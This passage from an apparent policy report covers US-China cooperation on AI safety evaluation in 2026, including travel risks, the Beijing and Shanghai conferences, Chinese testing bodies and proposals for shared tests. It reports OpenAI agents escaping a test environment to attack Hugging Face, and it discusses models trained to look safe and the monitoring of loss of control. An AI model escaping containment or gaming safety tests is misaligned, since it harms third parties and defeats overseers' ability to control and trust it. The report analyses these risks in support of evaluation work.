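Several of the warnings apply directly to researchers. The department lists academics among the people China has interrogated, detained or expelled under its national security laws. Officials can classify documents and data as state secrets after the fact, and have detained people for academic research or for using material publicly available in China. Travellers should assume that the security services can read any message they send to or from the country. An evaluator can present a published benchmark,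 but would be unwise to bring secret test questions or discuss them by email while in China.

According to the department, China has disproportionately investigated Americans of Chinese descent for espionage, and may target people with past or present ties to the US government or people travelling on government-funded programmes. A professor whose trip is paid for by a federal grant might face more risk than a colleague with private funding. Chinese-American researchers often have the language skills and contacts that make a visit useful, but they face more suspicion in China and, as the China Initiative showed, in the United States.

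In a recent example of the dangers the State Department lists, Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province on 3 June 2026, AFP reports. The US government considers the detention improper, while China says Min Zin is suspected of breaking Chinese law. Neither AFP nor the State Department describes a case involving an AI safety researcher. The department also does not publish the number of detentions alongside the number of visitors, so a researcher deciding whether to attend a conference in Shanghai cannot tell from its list how likely each danger is.

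### Visas, employers and suspicion at home

Americans still need a visa to enter or pass through China, except in very limited circumstances. Most can apply for a ten-year, multiple-entry tourist visa, which could spare regular visitors repeated applications. But Song and Guan say that a foreigner's activities must match the visa, so a speaker would need to check that a tourist visa covers a conference.

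The September 2026 regulation made entry somewhat stricter. An organisation that issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials verify it. A foreigner who gives false information in an application may be barred from entering for one to five years, and China can refuse entry to people on its sanctions lists. These rules should cause little trouble for an honest speaker with a genuine invitation, but organisers have to write invitation letters more carefully.

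US government employees must follow their own department's policy on travel to China, even for private trips. For staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, that means the Commerce Department's policy. That policy may help explain why the US government had no presence at WAIC in 2025, but travel risk cannot be the only reason, since the centre was also missing from the participant lists of both Singapore exchanges. The State Department's advisory does not bind university or company staff, but their employers or state governments may have their own rules.

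Fear of the American government can also keep people away. Ren Mengye, who described the worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real". An anonymous computer scientist at a leading public university is very careful about contact with colleagues in China for fear of unwanted scrutiny, although all of the scientist's research is public. Neither described any law against giving such a talk, but they worry that an investigator, employer or funder might later treat an innocent visit as suspicious.

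A US court sentenced Charles Lieber, a former Harvard scientist, for concealing an affiliation with a Chinese recruitment programme, not for lecturing in China. A researcher who tells their university about a visit and accepts no undisclosed post or payment is at much less legal risk. But researchers still have reason for caution, because even an investigation that ends without charges can take up time and money and damage a reputation.

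### The case for going

Three Americans with more reason than most to worry about detention went to China in April 2026. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall heads the AI Policy Network and previously worked at the Pentagon's AI centre. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who had co-written the history of CnAISDA's founding, previously worked at OpenAI. Kelly and Beall belong to groups that the State Department says China may target.

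Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount in *Ahead of Beijing* that they arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later. They spoke about loss of control over AI at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for detecting warning signs before an AI system escapes human control. The method resembles the Chinese evaluators' yellow lines. Elmgren described ways to supervise very complex systems, including monitoring them in several layers, studying models' inner workings and using other AI systems as overseers. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint.

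Kelly and colleagues argue that staying away "does not make the risk smaller" and leaves Americans absent while others write the frameworks. They also say some of their most substantive conversations happened in corridors, over meals and in private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Such conversations are especially valuable if Chinese company researchers cannot easily travel, because an American who goes to Shanghai may meet people who could not have come to Singapore.

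Their trip is weaker evidence that visiting China is safe. If one visit in a hundred led to detention or an exit ban, there would still be a 97% chance (0.99^3) that all three would return without trouble. They travelled before the detention of Min Zin and the new exit regulation, and shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, when both governments had reason to avoid an incident. The claim that the visit succeeded is also their own, and they name no Chinese participant and no agreement to compare tests.

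A visitor who wants to discuss thresholds, warning signs or published results can learn a lot in China without carrying anything confidential. Comparing secret test questions or ways of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would be riskier and less useful, since the Chinese participants may not be free to answer. Kelly and colleagues described their trip as preparation for more serious dialogue, and planned to continue at WAIC that July.

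## The Beijing and Shanghai conferences of summer 2026

By the summer of 2026, some researchers at Chinese companies needed permission for any trip abroad, so Americans had the best chance of meeting them in China. BAAI opened its eighth conference in Beijing on 12 June, and WAIC ran in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Evaluation played a small part in Beijing and a much larger one in Shanghai, where participants discussed several ways the two countries could work together on it.

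### Diffie and Barto in Beijing

More than 10,000 people attended the BAAI conference and over 5 million watched online, according to a BAAI press release on Barchart (2026). The conference covered safety along with robots, agents, education and new computing hardware. BAAI also unveiled Physis-v0.1, a model designed to predict how the physical world behaves (CGTN, 2026). In 2023, the conference devoted a full day to safety, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. BAAI's 2026 release lists no speakers from those companies.

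Two Turing Award winners spoke at the opening. Whitfield Diffie, an American who shared the 2015 award for helping to found modern cryptography, spoke in person on "Security For AI Agents". According to HyperAI Super Neural's summary in *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026), he wanted developers to confine agents more strictly and to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reports that he also thought AI could help people test cryptographic systems.

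Confinement matters to evaluators because a realistic hacking test requires a model to attack something, and the attack has to stay inside the test. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A formal proof could show that a barrier blocks every escape route its designers described, but it would not cover any they left out.

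Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He warned that designers can specify the reward wrongly, so that the system earns it without doing what they wanted. Evaluators can make a similar mistake. If a test rewards answers that merely look safe, developers who train for a high score may get a model that is good at looking safe. BAAI emphasized Diffie's in-person attendance but did not specify how Barto took part.

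Other speakers discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Panellists from Tsinghua, the phone maker Xiaomi and elsewhere agreed that it might speed up future advances. They were more hopeful than Zheng Nanning, who had warned at WAIC a year earlier that such systems could develop beyond human control. BAAI also demonstrated an agent that searches for harmful proteins and checks its predictions in a laboratory. Such a tool might help evaluators judge whether a model's biological designs are dangerous, but it could also help someone make harmful proteins.

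BAAI did not publish a count of American participants, and its release names only two Americans, Diffie and Barto, among the year's speakers. There is therefore no way to tell whether others stayed away because of the Entity List.

### Xi Jinping at WAIC

Xi Jinping opened WAIC on 17 July with a keynote, his first in the conference's nine years. The event was larger than in 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 1,568 experts, nearly 160 forums and more than 1,100 companies. In-person visits passed 400,000, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*.

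Foreign guest speakers made up 432 of the experts, or about 28%. The city did not break this number down by nationality or report how many attended in person. At least a few took part remotely. UNICEF's chief information officer, Kaan Cetinturk, joined a Tsinghua forum by video, and Yoshua Bengio apparently did the same for Concordia AI's forum. The total therefore shows how international the programme was, but not how many foreign speakers an evaluator in Shanghai could have met.

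One of the four main points in Xi's speech was about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a reference to American export controls.

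Specialists who commented on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* were especially interested in two phrases, "loss of control" and "inherent and secondary risks". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies knew of no earlier occasion when Xi had applied "loss of control" specifically to AI. "Inherent and secondary risks" seems to distinguish dangers that arise within an AI system from those that follow from its use. Arcesati thought the wording might show growing worry about unpredictable systems, but was not convinced that Chinese leaders shared foreign safety researchers' concern about systems that pursue the wrong goals.

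Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw safety becoming a higher priority for Chinese leaders, who used to mention it briefly near the end of a speech. Lu linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, which had made the dangers seem less remote. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release. If that happens, Chinese evaluators will have more work and more reason to compare methods. Xi set no threshold and did not assign the testing to any agency.

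Much of the conference discussion was about AI agents. Samm Sacks, a New America researcher who attended, heard speakers ask whether agents should be legally liable and whether agents from one country could work with those from another. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that many experts at the forums thought threats were developing faster than society's defences. He also noticed more discussion of cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

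On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. No major Western democracy joined. The agreement was China's largest diplomatic achievement that week, but it had little to do with evaluation, because WAICO is meant mainly to help developing countries acquire AI skills and technology.

### The closed-door dialogue of 18 July

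The most direct discussion of testing took place on the evening of 18 July, when CnAISDA brought together more than 70 people at the West Bund convention centre. Three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted the event. Participants discussed how to evaluate advanced AI that might threaten critical infrastructure, and whether countries could accept one another's safety standards.

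The participants came from universities, think tanks and companies. They included members of the WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance, one of the co-hosts. The only speakers named in its published account are Chinese, so it is unclear whether the Americans run tests or study policy.

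Andrew Yao opened the meeting by presenting his Tsinghua team's latest safety benchmarks and its work on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Automation lets a small team run many more attempts than people could supervise, and lets it repeat the whole test whenever a developer updates the model. But the result also depends on the software that writes or grades the questions, so another laboratory would need to examine that software before trusting the score.

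Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The first two are familiar to American evaluators. Long-horizon loss of control presumably means that an agent drifts out of human control during a long task. Cognitive erosion, the weakening of people's own thinking, is harder to fit into a model evaluation because it happens to users over months, so a laboratory would have to study people.

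He argued that evaluators could build trust through open methods, common standards and tests that others can reproduce. This openness conflicts with the need to keep some questions secret. A laboratory can publish its scoring rules, software and number of attempts while withholding the questions, but then outsiders can reproduce only part of the test.

Three keynote speakers followed, and what they proposed to measure differed a great deal:

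| Speaker | Subject | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | National AI capability | A country's ability to use and govern AI |
| Xu Wei, Tsinghua | Safety benchmarks | A model's behaviour or abilities |
| Xu Jia, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety Capability Maturity Model | How well safety practices are developed |

Earlier that day Xue had launched a draft index of national AI capacity based on data from 92 countries. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) explains that the index combines a country's ability to turn computing power, data and talent into economic value with the quality of its regulation. A government could use the index to find weaknesses in its rules, but not to tell whether a particular model is dangerous.

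The Safety Capability Maturity Model is more relevant to evaluation. Maturity models in other industries usually rank organisations by level, from improvised work to consistent, measured procedures. An AI developer might start by testing only when an employee thinks of it, then adopt a written procedure, and later use the results of each test to improve the next. The organisers have not published the levels or the evidence a company would need to reach them.

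Grading procedures has an advantage for two countries that do not trust each other, because an assessor can inspect records and interview staff without receiving the model. It would also address a weakness of the Chinese company commitments, in which companies promise testing without specifying how well they must do it. But a high level would not prove that a model is safe, because a company can follow an excellent procedure and still miss a dangerous ability nobody thought to test for. A careless company, meanwhile, may release a small model that can do little harm.

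In the open discussion, participants talked about evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards, and what safety institutes should do. The organisers announced no agreement to run a joint test, but they said CnAISDA would represent China in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. This gave foreign institutes interested in mutual recognition a clearer idea of whom to approach than they had after the 2025 Action Plan. CnAISDA still could not require a company to provide a model.

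### Concordia AI's forum and its risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum brought together Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, and UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed recursive self-improvement, international governance, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. These subjects overlap because a developer that releases the weights of a model that can do AI research cannot later stop other people from using the model to improve itself.

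On 19 July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the conference. The platform repeatedly tests models from different developers with the same method, so readers can track how risk changes over time. A single assessment, such as the 18-model study of 2025, shows only how models compared when the laboratory tested them.

The first version, in 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: hacking, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. It gave each model a Risk Index in each area, based on the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards worked. Over a year, the highest index reached by any model rose 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

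Those figures describe the riskiest model released so far in each area, so they cannot fall even if every later model is safer. Among individual model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had consistently low indices, while the indices of some others, including DeepSeek and Qwen, rose early and then fell.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after the launch of version 2.0, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports can be true, because an index of this kind can rise sharply while safeguards improve.

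Suppose an index multiplies a model's capability, scored out of 100, by the share of dangerous requests that get past its safeguards. A model with a capability of 20 and safeguards that fail 50% of the time has an index of 10. If its successor has a capability of 80 and safeguards that fail 40% of the time, the index more than triples to 32, even though the safeguards are better. Concordia AI's actual formula may differ, but readers of any index that combines the two also need to see the separate results for capability and safeguards.

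Harder tasks, more attempts or better tools can change a model's score even when the model has not changed, so scores from the old and new versions are comparable only if Concordia AI tested some of the same models on both. For a company deciding whether to release a model, knowing whether a score crossed a threshold is more useful than knowing how much it rose, provided the company knows which danger the threshold concerns and how it was set.

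Concordia AI is independent of the developers it monitors in the sense that it sells no competing model, but it does paid work, including an assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned. Payment does not prove bias, and the assessment included several unflattering results, but outsiders still have a reason to ask for enough detail to repeat the tests.

### Two American views of China's evaluators

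Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin attended WAIC as fellows of the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies and promotes relations with Asia. Each wrote an essay for *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Triolo was impressed by the AI testing institutions, while Graylin was struck by how little safety mattered to AI companies.

Triolo saw China's AI safety work as a network whose members do different jobs, and thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single safety institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. At WAIC, Zhou Bowen described a continuous process for testing a model's abilities, its safety, and its behavior as an agent with access to tools.

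In Beijing, Tsinghua works on international standards, and Zeng Yi's institute studies which risks evaluators should look for. The institute's ForesightSafety Bench covers both catastrophic and more familiar risks. Triolo compared the Beijing groups with the American government's testing centre and with the scientists who write the International AI Safety Report. He thought the whole network could be an important partner for foreign evaluators.

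#### A laboratory that judges its competitors

Triolo also pointed out a weakness in Shanghai AI Laboratory, the network's most capable member. It might evaluate competitors' models while also developing its own frontier models, doing government-supported research and engaging in commercial activities. He found little public evidence that it could require Alibaba or DeepSeek to submit a model before release, or that its findings automatically influenced regulators.

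Model builders can contribute to evaluation because they know how training changes a model's behaviour, how to examine its internal activity and how a benchmark can leak into the training data. An outside tester who can only send questions through a public interface may miss all of this. But a laboratory could be too lenient with its own model or too harsh on a rival's. Even if the laboratory is fair, another company may refuse to give it an unreleased model for fear of revealing commercial secrets.

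American companies have had difficulty with a similar arrangement. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Testing an unreleased model would have required much more trust.

The US government's testing centre does not sell models and has no power to demand them, so it relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government up to 30 days of access before release but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The order does not directly mention testing. The main American advantage is therefore the five agreements and the centre's independence from the companies, rather than legal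 authority.

#### Safety as compliance

Graylin heard that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as rules to obey, not as a research goal. People close to the regulators told him that officials mainly want to keep prohibited or politically sensitive content out of AI systems and pay much less attention to weapons. Loss of control is largely absent from the companies' priorities. Graylin concluded that Americans would have more success proposing cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI than against AI that escapes human control.

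Several people in Shanghai also blamed American chip controls, arguing that companies short of computing power cut back on testing and that the US would ease the controls if it really cared about safety. The argument is plausible in terms of the computing power tests require, since ten attempts at a task use about ten times as much as one. But a company that prefers training to testing might use any additional chips for more training. The argument would be more convincing if a company promised to reserve a fixed share of new computing power for safety tests and let outsiders check.

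The two accounts differ largely because Triolo was describing China's evaluators and Graylin its companies. Evaluators can become more skilled while companies do little more than the law requires. Chinese developers have published few safety results, which supports Graylin, while the technical work of Shanghai AI Laboratory supports Triolo. The disagreement matters most to officials because, if Graylin is right, an agreement between evaluators will not change which models companies release.

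Events in the autumn somewhat supported Triolo's view. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and that Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi's developer had taken steps to limit the use of its models in cyber-attacks. These changes suggest that Graylin's description was already becoming less accurate, though a regulator's warning and a new department do not show how thoroughly a company tests.

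### Four proposals for cooperation

Graylin thought the clearest practical plan came from a session on AGI cooperation. The speakers borrowed from private international law, which determines which country's rules apply in a cross-border dispute without requiring countries to adopt the same laws. They argued that the United States and China could likewise keep their own AI rules and agree only on how to exchange certain information. Four proposals from the conference would carry out parts of this plan.

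#### Shared test suites

If both countries used the same tasks, software and scoring rules, they could tell real differences between models from differences between the laboratories testing them. CAICT had made a related proposal in Geneva earlier that July, calling on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks.

A common suite of test questions is difficult to share because each additional laboratory with access makes a leak more likely. The two governments also disagree about what safety means, and the suite could include China's rules on political content, which the United States would not want to endorse.

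The laboratories could limit the suite to dangers that both governments recognise, such as hacking, and share a method for writing questions instead of a fixed list. Each side would then use that method to write new questions. To check that the two sets are equally hard, both laboratories could run them on an older public model and compare the scores before testing a new model.

#### Mutual recognition

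Each government would have to trust the other country's testers. An American official would have to rely on a Chinese laboratory that may build competing models and depends on a government the official regards as a rival. A Chinese official would face the same problem with results from an American company. The US also does not require companies to pass a safety test before release, so a Chinese result could not count towards an American approval.

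Recognition could begin with results that the other side can check. American evaluators can download a Chinese open-weight model and rerun the test instead of relying on the first laboratory's report. The two sides would need to decide in advance how closely the results must match. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task and each laboratory makes 100 attempts, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about four times in ten by chance alone. With 2,500 attempts each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

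This method works less well in the other direction because the strongest American models are closed. It also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their weights. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop, although news reports that month described plans for tighter export controls on advanced models. When China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn, Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

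#### A common incident vocabulary

Under this proposal, the two countries would use the same categories for AI accidents and attacks, the same reporting form, and the same thresholds for deciding which incidents need an urgent response. Its supporters cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, while still adversaries, adopted rules and signals to prevent naval collisions and other dangerous encounters that could start a war.

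Ships can see each other, however, while an AI incident can happen inside one company's computers, and the company may have strong reasons to conceal it. A shared vocabulary would not make anyone report a failure, and a detailed report might show a rival where to attack. The argument for the proposal is that countries would have to do very little. They could start with incidents that already affect outsiders and leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

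The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly an incident can involve both countries' technology. The attackers were agents from an American company. The defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after an American model refused to help, according to Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues. With a shared set of categories, officials in both countries could have described the event in the same terms from the start, but they would still have had to decide whether one government should notify the other.

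#### A standard like the atomic energy agency's

Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the United Nations. He considered this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he encountered.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is flawed because, as Stuart Russell had pointed out in Beijing three years earlier, nobody knew what an AI inspector should measure. Nuclear inspectors can seal a storage room, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in minutes. An AI inspection agency would also need access to the trade secrets of companies in both countries.

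Supporters can reply that an international body could set standards without carrying out inspections. It could first specify how to report a hacking test, for example, and add harder subjects as the science improves. This would be more useful than waiting for an agency that can measure everything. But it would make the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency rather misleading, since much of that agency's influence comes from its inspections.

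Graylin also considered a broader objection to the openings he heard about, that under each one Beijing would give up little while Washington could give up a good deal, especially if it removed Chinese companies from its restricted lists in return. This was the request he heard most often. He accepted that China had selfish motives but argued that an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on the present and gives each side something it can verify. He saw a more serious obstacle in Washington, where no organisation was equipped to carry out a technical agreement with China and no political coalition was likely to sustain one.

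### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint plan for testing. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chow (2026) recounts in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that talks resumed under President Trump after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, when both sides agreed to a new round on AI safety.

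Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in the United States, but it could make Chinese evaluators more guarded if they think their explanations will be used as intelligence. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security, makes a more cooperative case. He and his interviewer discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks as concerns the two countries share, which fits Graylin's advice to start with misuse.

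Triolo expected the September summit to include the first real discussion of rules for frontier models. Trump and Xi ended their meeting in Washington on 25 September with a two-month extension of their trade truce, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). The US also announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

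Researchers kept meeting while the officials prepared for the next round. In October, Concordia AI's delegation visited OpenAI and talked to technical staff about international cooperation on AI risks. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration was meanwhile considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase from WAIC about keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*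 (2026) that no written statement from the meeting included that agreement.

Only one of the four Shanghai proposals, the common incident vocabulary, has a clear counterpart in these talks. Officials who use an incident channel have to agree on what counts as an incident and how serious it must be before one side calls the other. The governments have not published such definitions. The idea also may not have come from WAIC, since experts had been discussing crisis channels for years. Neither government has announced a shared test suite, an arrangement for mutual recognition or support for an international evaluation standard.
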